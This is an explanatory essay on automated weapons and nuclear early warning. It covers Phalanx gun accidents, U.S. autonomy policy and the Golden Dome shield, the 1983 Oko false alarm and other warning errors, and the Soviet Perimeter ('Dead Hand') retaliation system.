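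The gun's computer made that mistake, and nobody had time to correct it. The Missouri was also too close to be safe. Phalanx is effective only to about 1,500 metres, but its rounds can fly about 5,500, so it can hurt people far outside the area it can defend.

A person played a bigger part in the June 1996 accident. During an exercise in the Pacific, an American A-6 attack aircraft was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri to shoot at. The ship's Phalanx locked on to the aircraft instead and shot it down. Both crew members ejected and survived. Investigators concluded that the ship's gunnery officer had given the order to fire before the A-6 had left the area the gun could engage. The order in effect armed the gun and left it to select between the aircraft and the towed target.

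The worst of these errors happened during an exercise in October 1989. The Phalanx gun on USS El Paso hit a target drone, then treated the falling drone as a new threat and fired again. The rounds struck the bridge of USS Iwo Jima and killed an officer.

These accidents were much less deadly than the loss of Flight 655, mostly because the gun was at sea and had a short range. A ship at sea usually has few other ships within 5 kilometres. An airliner at cruising altitude is out of range, though one near an airport might not be. The software's speed limits and closing test exclude most other traffic. Crews also keep the gun out of automatic mode most of the time, which may matter more than any of these tests.

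The off switch contributes least, because an operator can hardly notice a mistake, decide and react within a burst of two or three seconds. Its main use is to end the danger after the first error by stopping the gun from engaging another target.

Engineers had to replace some of these protections when the U.S. military moved the gun ashore to defend bases against rockets and mortars. Armour-piercing rounds that miss at sea fall into the water, but over a town they would fall on people, so the land version fires explosive rounds that destroy themselves in the air.

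As with Aegis, calculating an error rate from this record would require a count of what flew past the guns. Most of the accidents happened in exercises, where crews fire often and other ships and aircraft are deliberately close by.

### The exemption for local defence

American policy treats guns like Phalanx differently from most autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) normally requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a similar panel to approve it again before fielding. A defensive system can skip both reviews if an operator supervises it and it engages only "materiel targets" (equipment rather than people). To qualify, it must also provide "local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks" on a staffed installation or a crewed ship, vehicle or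 aircraft.

The exemption removes only the senior reviews. The armed services must still test the weapon realistically, train its operators and have lawyers review it. The directive's general requirement for human judgment still applies, and commanders need specific approval before using the weapon outside the exempt purposes.

Two of the conditions, human supervision and the limit to equipment targets, protect people less than they seem to. Supervision means that an operator can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". An operator can realistically do this with Phalanx only because the gun's short range limits the damage from one burst. The same supervision of a longer-range weapon would offer much less protection. A rule that limits targets to equipment would not obviously have excluded the Tornado that Patriot shot down in 2003, because a crewed aircraft is equipment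 with people inside it.

The meaning of "local" has also widened. The 2012 version of the directive covered fixed defence of crewed installations and defence on board crewed platforms. The 2023 version added networked defence, in which the weapon can be away from the place it protects, and a separate exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Both additions have good military reasons. For example, one ship's missile may be better placed to protect another ship. But the further the weapon is from what it protects, the more likely a mistake is to hurt people who had no part in arming the weapon.

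Officials do not always describe the policy accurately. A Defense Department official told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), however, the directive requires a person to judge the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself. The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon supports this reading. The agency's *Defense Primer* (2026) adds that U.S. policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons.

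In an April 2026 paper, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, proposed a firmer rule. Congress would require at least five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule, and time-critical defences would be exempt. That exemption is necessary because the missile in the example above leaves only five seconds for the entire response. The group is mainly worried about newer weapons. Aegis and Patriot follow rules that engineers can trace after an accident, whereas a machine-learning system learns its rules from data and may make errors with high confidence in a setting unlike its training. Phalanx's tests are crude, but anyone investigating the Missouri accident could work out which ones the chaff had passed.

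### The overdue revision

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive. No new version seems to have appeared in public by early December, so the 2023 text is still the version to use. Congress might learn of a change before the public does. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that the Pentagon must tell the defence committees about any change within 30 days and explain it.

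A week after the memorandum, the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, asking how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revised policy sped up fielding, shortened testing or left less to operators' judgment. In the letter, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he warned that weaker safeguards risked friendly fire and civilian harm. Horowitz was calmer, telling Breaking Defense that there was "a lot more continuity here than change" and that policy should adapt as the technology does.

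The memorandum supports both reactions. It calls for removing barriers to rapid deployment, but also for AI that is reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A weapon that fires first and lets an operator stop it afterwards could meet that definition. In July, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that senators were advancing their own rules, though a panel's approval does not make them law.

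### Talks at the United Nations

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. There is still no binding agreement on autonomous weapons. Roughly 30 countries have called for a pre-emptive ban, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Congress signals where the next U.S. wars will be won*, which summarizes the congressional researchers.

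Many other governments prefer a two-part approach, which would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and regulate the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed a version that would ban weapons whose effects people cannot adequately predict and weapons designed to target people. For other autonomous weapons, it would limit the types of target and the area, duration and situations of use, and require human supervision. A ship's gun such as Phalanx, used at sea, could meet most of those limits with little change, so even a fairly strict treaty might allow it.

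In December 2024, the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for a resolution that set up further consultations in New York. The Geneva group has a mandate to draft elements of an agreement and was due to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. But the convention works by consensus, so a single government can block a new protocol. The General Assembly can pass a resolution over a major military power's objection, but it can't make that country join a treaty.

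### Does the reasoning stretch to Golden Dome?

Golden Dome is a planned American shield against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles. President Donald Trump ordered work on it in January 2025 and that May put the cost at $175 billion. The plan includes orbiting interceptors that would hit a missile during its boost phase, the first few minutes of flight, while its engines are burning.

The order listed sensors and interceptors to build but did not settle how much of the decision to fire would be automatic. The official quoted by NOTUS promised a human in the loop for "critical operational decisions" in general. Firing at another country's rocket would surely qualify, but the official overstated how much human involvement the existing directive requires, so the promise may mean less than it appears to.

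How much automation the shield needs depends on which part of it fires. An intercontinental missile flies for about half an hour, mostly through space. Officers controlling an interceptor that hits it there could have several minutes to decide, so the argument for automating Phalanx hardly applies. They would have far less time in the boost phase.

Suppose a missile's engines burn for 180 seconds and the satellites need 60 to detect and track it. An interceptor then has 120 seconds to reach it. If a person takes 30 of those to decide whether to fire, the interceptor can cover only three quarters of the distance, and the area it can protect shrinks to 9/16 of its original size. Restoring the coverage would take about 78% more interceptors, or about 9% more if the decision took five seconds. These figures are rough, but they suggest that a government could make time for a human decision by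 putting more interceptors in orbit. A ship has no equivalent way to gain time, because the horizon limits how far away it can detect an incoming missile.

The two weapons also differ in the features that have kept the harm from Phalanx small:

| Feature | Phalanx | Boost-phase interceptor in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | About 1.5 km effective, 5.5 km at most | Hundreds of kilometres |
| What it looks for | A fast object closing on the ship | A rising rocket, which could be a missile or a space launch |
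| When it is armed | When a crew expects an attack | Probably at all times |
| Harm from a mistake | To nearby ships and aircraft | To anyone aboard the rocket, and possibly a war |

Supporters can fairly reply that a rocket's exhaust is bright and hard to mistake for an airliner, and that a missile has nobody on board. They can also argue that if a warhead would kill 100,000 people and a mistaken shot would kill three astronauts, firing would reduce expected deaths whenever the probability of an attack exceeded about 0.003%.

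That threshold leaves out how the rocket's owner might respond. If a mistaken shot had a 1% chance of starting a war that killed 10 million people, its expected harm would also be about 100,000 deaths, and the threshold would rise to 50%. Both numbers are invented, and no one knows the right ones. Critics of the shield worry about this kind of instability, about decoys, and about rivals building more missiles to overwhelm it. Russia and China jointly called the plan destabilizing in May 2025.

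Keeping the system armed at all times makes false alarms more likely. More than 250 rockets launch towards orbit each year, and no one has yet fired a nuclear missile at the United States. If the software mistook one in 1,000 rocket launches for an attack, it would raise a false alarm about once every four years. Advance notices of launches and limits on where the interceptors may fire would prevent many of these errors. A person with a launch schedule might catch others, but only if the software did not already have the schedule.

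A shield over a whole country therefore seems well outside the directive's exemption for local defence, even with the networked systems added in 2023. The Pentagon could still let it fire automatically, but would have to put the system through the senior reviews unless the deputy defence secretary waived them in a case of "urgent military need". The scope of the reviews could also depend on what counts as the weapon. CSIS argues that the software that combines sensor data, chooses targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. Under that definition, the reviewers would have to examine Golden Dome's command software as well as its interceptors.

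## The Oko false alarm of 1983 and other nuclear warning errors

Golden Dome's satellites would have to recognize missile launches. Soviet and American warning satellites have done this since the 1970s, and both countries' warning systems have reported attacks that never happened. None of these systems had the authority to fire. Software raised the alarms, and people decided whether to believe them and how to respond. But those people had to consider nuclear retaliation, and an intercontinental missile arrives about half an hour after launch.

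### What the Oko satellites looked for

Oko was the first Soviet system of warning satellites. Each satellite carried a telescope with an infrared sensor to detect the hot exhaust of a missile. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) reports that the sensor could detect a burning motor against the background of space, but not against the Earth's surface. The satellites therefore viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle, so that a rising missile would appear against space, above the edge of the planet.

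The satellites flew in elongated orbits that reached about 39,700 km from the Earth, and each could watch the missile fields for about six hours a day. Four were enough for continuous coverage. The designers planned for nine, mainly so that several could watch the same area and sunlight would be less likely to blind them all at once.

Analysts have usually attributed the satellites' grazing viewing angle to poor Soviet sensors, but Podvig thinks other reasons mattered about as much. The system only had to detect missiles launched from American soil. A satellite parked high above the United States would have been out of sight of any ground station in the Soviet Union. The early satellites also lasted only about two years, too short to justify the cost of launching them into that kind of orbit. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) adds that sunlight reflected from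 the Earth passes through a lot of air to reach a satellite at a grazing angle, and the air absorbs much of the infrared.

The Soviet military put Oko on combat duty in 1982, although it was still unreliable. Of the first 13 satellites, only seven had worked for more than 100 days, and the software had problems too.

### How sunlight came to look like missiles

Shortly after midnight in Moscow on 26 September 1983, the satellite Cosmos 1382 was near the top of its orbit, monitoring the United States. Forden and colleagues calculated that a straight line from the satellite through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main American missile field, would have reached the sun.

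Clouds usually scatter sunlight in all directions. But near the equinox, the sun, the missile fields and the satellite could line up so that high clouds acted as mirrors. High clouds also have less air above them to absorb infrared light. The angle engineers had chosen to suppress reflected sunlight therefore made it far stronger. As different clouds reflected the sunlight, the computer reported one launch after another.

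The alignment can be calculated, but the three authors call the clouds a "guess". They find some support in the backup satellite that the Soviet Union added in 1984, which watched the same fields from a different direction. This is weak evidence, because Podvig's history shows that the Soviet Union had registered the satellite's position in 1981, two years before the alarm. Podvig also reports a later finding that the software could not properly handle reflections of the sun, which fits the explanation better.

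### Petrov's decision

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of the bunker south of Moscow that received the satellite data and had to validate any warning of an attack. A klaxon sounded, and the system reported one launch and then four more. Petrov later recalled that the computer gave the alarm its highest reliability rating. If the computer based that rating on the same flashes of light that had set off the alarm, the rating added no independent evidence.

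According to Physics Today, Petrov later gave three reasons for doubting the alarm: he expected an American attack to involve a barrage of missiles, he distrusted the new satellite system, and the ground radars showed nothing unusual.

The small number of missiles was good evidence of a false alarm if Petrov was right that an American first strike would be large. To illustrate with invented figures, if a real attack would show only five missiles one time in 100 and a fault would do so half the time, then seeing five multiplies the odds of a fault over an attack by 50. But a large attack might also show only a few missiles at first, so this evidence became strong only as time passed without further launches.

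The radars were less help at first because they could detect warheads only after they rose above the horizon, when perhaps 15 of the 30 minutes remained. Until then, the radar screens would have been blank even in a real attack. If Petrov decided in the first few minutes, he must have relied on the number of missiles and his distrust of the system.

Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. They may already have known about the alarm, since Forden and colleagues infer from his account that the General Staff was calling him for information. Investigators later examined his conduct, and he believed they wanted to blame him for the flaws of a system that the military had rushed into service.

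Much of this story, including the number of launches, Petrov's reasons and the phone calls, rests on his own interviews. Podvig, writing on the website Russian Nuclear Forces (2022), cites a semi-official Russian history that also mentions the alarm, though it gives the date as July 1983. The alarm led to a "stern conversation" between the defence minister and the system's chief designer. Podvig sees no reason to doubt Petrov's account. Still, people can misremember how they reached a decision, especially one they have often had to explain, and Petrov's memory can't be checked against public tapes, as the Vincennes crew's could.

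### Did he prevent a war?

Popular accounts often credit Petrov with preventing all-out nuclear war. NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World*, for example, suggests that his decision may have done so. Podvig admires what Petrov did but disagrees, and points out that Petrov himself never seems to have made the claim.

Podvig argues that the Soviet Union had organized its forces to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived. In the 1980s it was also preparing to retaliate while an attack was still under way. Under either plan, leaders would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before launching. An alarm could at most have led them to issue a preliminary command, which made the forces ready to retaliate but launched nothing. People who tell the popular version of the 1983 alarm assume instead that the Soviet Union was ready to launch on warning, meaning that it would fire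 its missiles as soon as its sensors reported an attack.

Petrov's assessment was also only one of several checks. The computer automatically sent its alarm up the chain of command, and there were at least three command centres above Petrov's: those of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. Podvig is certain that someone would have recognized the error.

This certainty is hard to reconcile with Podvig's remark that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm. The officers above him had no better view of Montana than he did, and his confirmation would have removed one of their reasons to doubt the alarm. They did have the radars, which would have shown nothing when the warheads should have appeared. The argument about Soviet policy is stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the mistake, but it is not settled. Other analysts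 assume that Soviet leaders might have launched on warning in a crisis, and in 2000 Podvig and his two co-authors said it was unclear who could have ordered a launch at the time.

Petrov may well have kept a false report from gaining credibility during one of the tensest periods of the Cold War, though he probably did not stop an imminent missile launch. He could not know how his superiors would react.

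### Three other alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint U.S.-Canadian warning centre, showed a massive Soviet attack, with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, because someone had accidentally fed a test scenario into the live system. Harold Brown, the U.S. defense secretary, explained the episode to President Jimmy Carter in a memo that the White House aide William Odom passed on (Odom, *NORAD False Alarm*, 1979). The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no missiles. Officers at other command posts, who received some of the sensor data directly, noticed discrepancies within a minute, and officials judged the attack false in less than six minutes.

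By then, fighters had taken off, and so had the aircraft from which the president could command a nuclear war. Kimball (2019) writes that American bombers and missiles also went on full alert, but Brown told Carter in a memo that nobody had ordered higher alert measures for any nuclear forces. The memo is probably the better source, since Brown wrote it within two weeks of the alarm and only for the president, though he was also defending his department.

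A faulty computer chip caused a false alarm in June 1980. NORAD tested its lines to the other command posts by continuously sending them a message in the format of a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two U.S. senators, describes the alert that followed on 3 June. At about 2:26 a.m., a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The staff phoned NORAD, where nobody had seen anything, but bomber crews still went to their aircraft and started the engines.

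Command posts recognized the error within minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, and the numbers followed no logical pattern and differed from post to post. A command aircraft in the Pacific still took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat, because preparing it was part of the procedure already under way. Three days later, NORAD engineers reproduced the fault while looking for it, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

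The third case, on 25 January 1995, involved a real rocket. Russian radars detected a research rocket launched from Andøya in Norway that resembled a submarine-launched missile. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice had not reached the radar operators. Barrett explains in *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a RAND paper, that a single rocket could cause concern because one nuclear explosion high above Russia might disable its radars just before a much larger attack. Petrov's argument that nobody starts a war with a few missiles would not have ruled this out.

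| Alarm | Cause | What exposed the error |
|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | Test data in the live system | Satellites and radars showed nothing |
| 3 June 1980 | Faulty chip in the equipment that sent messages | No sensor detections, and inconsistent numbers |
| 26 September 1983 | Probably sunlight reflected from high clouds | Few missiles, and later no radar contact |
| 25 January 1995 | A real rocket that resembled a missile | Its course, which led away from Russia |

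Accounts differ on how serious the 1995 alarm became. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) treats it as the only known case in which a national leader explicitly considered an immediate nuclear response. Three years later, Barrett wrote more cautiously that the evidence does not clearly show that top Russian leaders ever believed the rocket was a submarine-launched missile.

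### Two kinds of sensor

The main technical safeguard against false alarms is to require confirmation from two different kinds of sensor, which engineers call dual phenomenology. A satellite detects the heat of a rocket motor, and a radar detects a solid object in flight. Sunlight on clouds can cause a false alarm from the satellite but produces no radar echo, while falling space debris can cause one from the radar but has no burning motor for the satellite to detect.

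If the errors are independent, the rule is very effective. Suppose, for illustration, that satellites give 100 misleading signals a year, radars give ten, and each signal takes 3.5 minutes to clear up. A misleading satellite signal would then overlap with a misleading radar signal about once in 75 years.

The rule cannot catch an error that occurs after the sensors' data are combined. The chip that failed in 1980 was in the equipment that sent out NORAD's conclusions, so a false message could reach the command posts even with every satellite and radar working. NORAD spokesmen told the senators that computers or communications equipment might send out false information two or three times a year. If even a few such errors looked like a confirmed attack, they would be far more common than the once-in-75-years coincidence.

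The command posts could detect these errors because they also received data directly from the satellites and one type of radar, not just from NORAD. Until June 1980, though, Strategic Air Command's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers at any sign of attack. Afterwards, under most conditions, the officer had to compare NORAD's data with the direct data first. NORAD also stopped using a test message that looked like an attack, and added a display so its staff could see what it was sending to others, which they previously could not.

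GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) described the 1979 and 1980 errors as preventable. NORAD had built a separate site for testing software so that test data could not enter the live system again. But the report predicted that some misleading radar reports would recur, because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions". GAO's 1985 testimony, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, reported that false events had continued.

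Both satellites and radar can detect a real rocket. In 1995, Russian officers could have used the Oko satellites to confirm that nothing had been launched from the American missile fields. But Soviet engineers had not designed the satellites to detect launches at sea, so the officers could not use them to rule out the sea launch that the radar operators feared.

Waiting for the second sensor also takes time. Barrett and colleagues use "launch on warning" for a launch that needs a report from only one kind of sensor, and "launch under attack" for one that waits for both. (Podvig uses "launch under attack" for a launch after the first nuclear explosions.) For missiles fired from the other country's territory, Barrett and colleagues' best estimate is that American leaders would have about 20 minutes left with one kind of sensor and 15 with both. For missiles from a submarine close to the American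 coast, they would have about three minutes with one and effectively none with both.

A country that can retaliate after being hit has less need to launch on warning. Perimeter, the Soviet system called Dead Hand, was partly meant to give generals confidence that they could still retaliate if they waited.

### Why a crisis makes minor alarms dangerous

American warning staff deal with alarms in stages. In 1979, according to Hart and Goldwater, duty officers held 78 conferences about detections that might have threatened North America, in addition to 1,544 routine ones. If the NORAD commander thought a threat was possible, a second conference brought in more senior officers. Only four of these second conferences took place in 1979 and the first half of 1980, one of them about real missiles that a Soviet submarine crew had fired for training. The third stage, which would have brought in the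 president, had never been needed.

Barrett and colleagues represent the path from alarm to war as a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from an accident to the failures that could combine to cause it. In calm times, a mistaken launch requires a false alarm to reach the second stage, officers to refer it to the national leader, and the leader to order a launch.

During a crisis, the tree has another branch. A minor alarm can now count as a serious one if staff have not resolved it by the time leaders must decide. Write w for the time available to decide and y for the average time needed to resolve an alarm. If resolution times follow an exponential distribution, as the model assumes, then

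probability that an alarm is still unresolved = e^(-w/y)

The model's most likely value for y is 3.5 minutes. At that value, if an alarm indicates missiles from Soviet territory and leaders have 20 minutes, the chance that it is still unresolved when time runs out is about 0.3%. The chance rises to about 40% if the alarm indicates missiles from a nearby submarine and they have 3.25 minutes.

At the 1979 rate of 78 a year, a 30-day crisis would include about six false alarms. If all of them suggested distant missiles, there would be about a 2% chance that at least one was still unresolved when the time to decide ran out. If they all suggested nearby submarines instead, two or three would probably still be unresolved, even with equally good sensors and staff, because there would be less time to decide.

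The paper treats the exponential distribution as an assumption that needs checking against data. Staff might also work faster in a crisis, or become more reluctant to dismiss anything. But there is evidence that crises weaken the safeguards in other ways. According to the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, quoted by Barrett and colleagues, NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and any two were enough for high confidence that an attack was under way. In a crisis, intelligence that an attack was likely could therefore take the place of the second sensor. NORAD also considered treating the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack.

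The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* reports that people were sceptical of the 1979 warning from the start, partly because tension was low, which seems to have helped. Petrov faced the 1983 alarm at a time of high tension.

### How likely was a war by mistake?

The published American figures cover 1977 to 1983, when there were between 43 and 255 first-stage conferences a year about possible threats. There were two second-stage conferences in each of three years and none in the other four, an average of 0.9 a year. If these second-stage conferences occurred at random, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate is roughly 0.3 to 1.9 a year. NORAD has released no such figures since the mid-1980s, and Barrett and colleagues had to assume that Soviet and Russian rates were similar.

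One estimate based on these figures and others put the yearly probability that the United States or Russia would launch missiles because of a false alarm at a median of 0.9% and a mean of 2%, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 7%. Under the assumption that leaders would never believe an alarm outside a crisis, the median fell to 0.3%, with an interval from 0.001% to 5%.

The intervals are wide because of uncertainty about the time available to decide, the yearly number of second-stage conferences, whether an alarm suggests land-based or submarine missiles, and whether a leader would order a launch. Evidence on leaders' decisions is especially scarce. For a crisis, the model treats every probability of launching from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which gives an average of 50%. For calm times, it uses the 1995 rocket as a single case in which a leader did not launch, which gives an average of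 one in three. Both averages seem high, and Barrett's later doubts about the 1995 case weaken the second. The paper recommends giving more weight to the ranges and trends than to particular values. The model is more useful for comparing remedies. In the model, the median risk falls by about two thirds if both countries keep their missile submarines far from each other's coasts.

The absence of an inadvertent nuclear war in the 37 years from 1975 to 2012 is also some evidence about the risk. If the risk was the same every year, this record rules out a yearly risk above about 8% with 95% confidence. But it is consistent with both 2% and 0.02%, which would make the chance of a war over a century about 87% and 2% respectively.

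Survivorship makes even this evidence harder to interpret. No alarm has led to a large nuclear war, but if one had, fewer people would be left to study the record. The chance of 37 years without such a war is 15% if the yearly risk is 5%, and 96% if it is 0.1%, so the peaceful record appears to favour the lower risk by about six to one. But if a war would have left only half as many people to look back on it, the share of all possible observers who see a peaceful record is 26% at the higher risk and 98% at the lower, and the ratio falls to under four to one. If a war would have left nobody, the record would not favour either figure.

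Philosophers disagree about whether to correct for the fact that only survivors can study the record. Even those who reject the correction should be careful with stories like Petrov's, because every alarm in the record either was stopped or did no harm. People would seem to catch every error in such a record, even if they had nearly missed several. The details of each alarm are better evidence than survival itself, because investigators can check how many safeguards failed and how many were left.

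### What people added

The warning software could assess whether a flash looked like a missile, but not whether the whole system might be wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that Oko would raise a false alarm like Petrov's on one night in 1,000, and that a real attack would come on one night in a million. Even if the system never missed an attack, an alarm would be about 1,000 times more likely to be false than real. Petrov could therefore be right to doubt a signal that the computer rated as highly reliable. He knew that the satellites were new, and he had expectations about how a war would start. According to Russian Nuclear Forces, Oko's designers were especially proud that computers made the assessment instead of people.

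In 1979 and 1980, the officers helped more simply, by comparing one screen with another and phoning colleagues to ask what they could see. A computer could have made many of the same comparisons, but NORAD added programs to check its outgoing messages against the incoming data only after people had caught the error. The officers were useful because they could make a check that nobody had thought to program.

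These cases show much less about review loss, because no real attack ever came. A crew that dismisses false alarms every week might dismiss a true one. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers of June 1980 could have dealt with a real attack if stray data had come just before it, but found no clear answer. Petrov's reasoning would also have failed if the United States had started an attack with five missiles.

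The harm from dismissing a real alarm would have depended on what the country planned to do with the warning. If Podvig is right about Soviet policy, the mistake would have delayed preparations to retaliate, but surviving forces could still have responded. A country that had to launch before the missiles landed could have lost its chance to retaliate. The Soviet Union could therefore tolerate a sceptical officer more easily than a country that relied on launching on warning.

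## Perimeter, the Soviet system called Dead Hand

A country that plans to retaliate only after nuclear weapons have hit it needs someone left alive to give the order. Soviet commanders feared that the first American missiles would kill everyone who could give it. By the mid-1980s they had a system, officially named Perimeter and nicknamed Dead Hand, for getting the order out anyway. No other country seems to have gone as far towards letting a machine start nuclear retaliation, but the people who worked on Perimeter disagree about how far it went.

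### The fear of decapitation

A decapitation strike targets the enemy's leaders and communications. Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's Central Committee on missiles, recalled that his department treated the early 1980s as a pre-war period and kept someone on duty every night. He singled out the Pershing II missiles that the United States began to place in West Germany in 1983. They could not reach most of the Soviet missile fields, so he thought their only possible target was the leadership in Moscow. (The United States maintained that they could not reach Moscow either.) *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon based on interviews with former Soviet officers and officials, includes his account.

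The communications were weak too. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995), a thesis that draws on the same interviews, reports that a single military cable linked Moscow with the Far East. Aleksei Kalashnikov, who headed the rocket forces' science committee, calculated that after a full-scale attack the Soviet Union could launch only 2% of its missiles. The rocket forces' own institute put the figure at 10%. General Andriian Danilevich, who advised the General Staff on nuclear doctrine, said that planners thought a tenth of the original arsenal would be enough to do unacceptable damage, a level the Soviet Union could barely reach by the institute's estimate and could not reach by Kalashnikov's.

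One answer was to launch before the American warheads landed. General Varfolomei Korobushin, who was responsible for the rocket forces' control systems, said that radar would confirm an attack about 14 minutes before the first impact. An order took 13 seconds to reach every launch site, and the missiles needed 60 seconds to get ready. If the leaders took ten minutes to decide, the missiles would launch less than three minutes before the first impact. But this plan would fail if any warhead reached Moscow sooner, and it required leaders to rely entirely on warning sensors that could be wrong, as they were in 1983.

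Danilevich said that the General Staff first worked on preventing unauthorized launches, then faced "the opposite question" of how to guarantee a launch. The two aims conflict because every lock against an unauthorized launch can also block a legitimate one. Avoiding false engagements conflicts with avoiding misses in the same way.

### From permission to launch

The most detailed account comes from Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who helped build the system and described it to the journalist Nicholas Thompson. According to Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, a launch required these steps:

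1. In a crisis, a senior official switches the system on. Until then it does nothing.
2. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. If they register one, the system checks its lines to the General Staff. If the lines still work, and 15 minutes to an hour pass without further signs of attack, it shuts down, on the assumption that someone is alive to decide.
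4. If the lines are dead, the authority to launch passes to duty officers in a deep bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.
5. If the officers act, command rockets take off and broadcast launch orders by radio to the missiles that have survived.

The command rockets carried transmitters instead of warheads, and each was linked to a particular cluster of missiles. Korobushin said that the command rockets' silos could withstand a pressure of 240 kilograms per square centimetre, more than twice the figure he gave for other missile silos. The United States had similar rockets, but Hines told Danilevich that someone had to push a button to launch one.

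The first step is the decision to arm the system, which is unusual because the people who make it expect to be dead before it takes effect. According to *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019), Russian launch orders normally need the agreement of at least two of three people: the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Perimeter lets leaders give permission in advance, to take effect only if an attack silences them.

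The officers in the bunker are the last people who can stop the process. Once the command rockets are in flight, the missiles can launch without their crews, who may also be dead.

### Two designs

Several former officials described a more automatic version, with no duty officers. In Kataev's account, a leader would "unblock" the system in a crisis. Sensors at each command rocket would then launch that rocket when they detected the light, shock, radiation or change in air density from a nuclear explosion. He did not mention any check on whether the General Staff was still in contact.

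| Step | Fully automatic design | Semi-automatic system |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | A leader unblocks the system in a crisis | A senior official switches it on in a crisis |
| Evidence of attack | Sensors at each command rocket | Sensors, then loss of contact with the General Staff |
| Decision to launch | None, as the sensors trigger the rockets | Duty officers in a bunker |
| If nobody acts after an explosion | The rockets launch | Nothing launches |

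The first design has no people in the loop once the leaders are dead, while the second keeps the duty officers in the loop, though they know very little about what has happened outside.

The journalist David Hoffman, whose book *The Dead Hand* (2009) draws on papers Kataev kept, concludes that the Soviet Union designed an automatic system, reconsidered, and built a semi-automatic one instead. In his account, three duty officers in a globe-shaped concrete bunker would decide whether to launch.

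### What the witnesses said

The public first heard of the system from Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, a newspaper article by a former American missile launch officer. Blair had interviewed scores of Russian officers, and wrote that thousands of warheads could launch "automatically" if the top commanders were dead. The officials whom Hines and others interviewed contradict one another:

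| Witness | Role | Was it built? | Who or what would trigger it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korobushin, 1992 | Rocket forces, control systems | Yes | Sensors, with no need for anyone to push a button |
| Danilevich, 1992 | General Staff, doctrine | Command rockets yes, automatic trigger no | The General Staff rejected automation as too dangerous |
| Kataev, 1993 | Central Committee, missiles | Yes, by the early 1980s | Sensors at each command rocket |
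| Viktor Surikov, 1993 | Missile research institute | Automatic trigger "never realized" | Sensors, in a design that he worked on |
| Yarynich, 2009 | Rocket forces, helped build it | Yes, by about 1984 | Duty officers in a bunker |

Korobushin's and Kataev's accounts are not independent, although they seem to confirm each other. Korobushin gave his interview in Kataev's office, with Kataev taking part, and Kataev gave his own description of the system six months later. Korobushin also had a reason to stress the automation. The interviewer had just asked him about an American directive that suggested targeting the Soviet leadership early in a war, and he replied that such targeting would have been futile.

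Surikov had less reason to mislead, since he was admitting that his superiors had turned down his own design. He told Hines and colleagues that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, had rejected the design on Korobushin's advice. If that is true, Korobushin helped to stop the machine and later assured an American that it existed. He may have been describing the system the Soviet Union did build and exaggerating how automatic it was.

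Hoffman's version explains most of the differences between these accounts. Surikov and Danilevich remembered the rejection of the automatic trigger, while Korobushin and Kataev knew that some system was in service. The dates still need explaining. Hines infers that Akhromeev rejected the trigger after becoming chief of the General Staff in September 1984. But on 13 November that year, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart, which Blair later identified as an exercise of the system. Engineers could hardly have designed a replacement in ten weeks, so they had probably been working on the command rockets and the bunker already, with the sensor trigger as a proposed addition.

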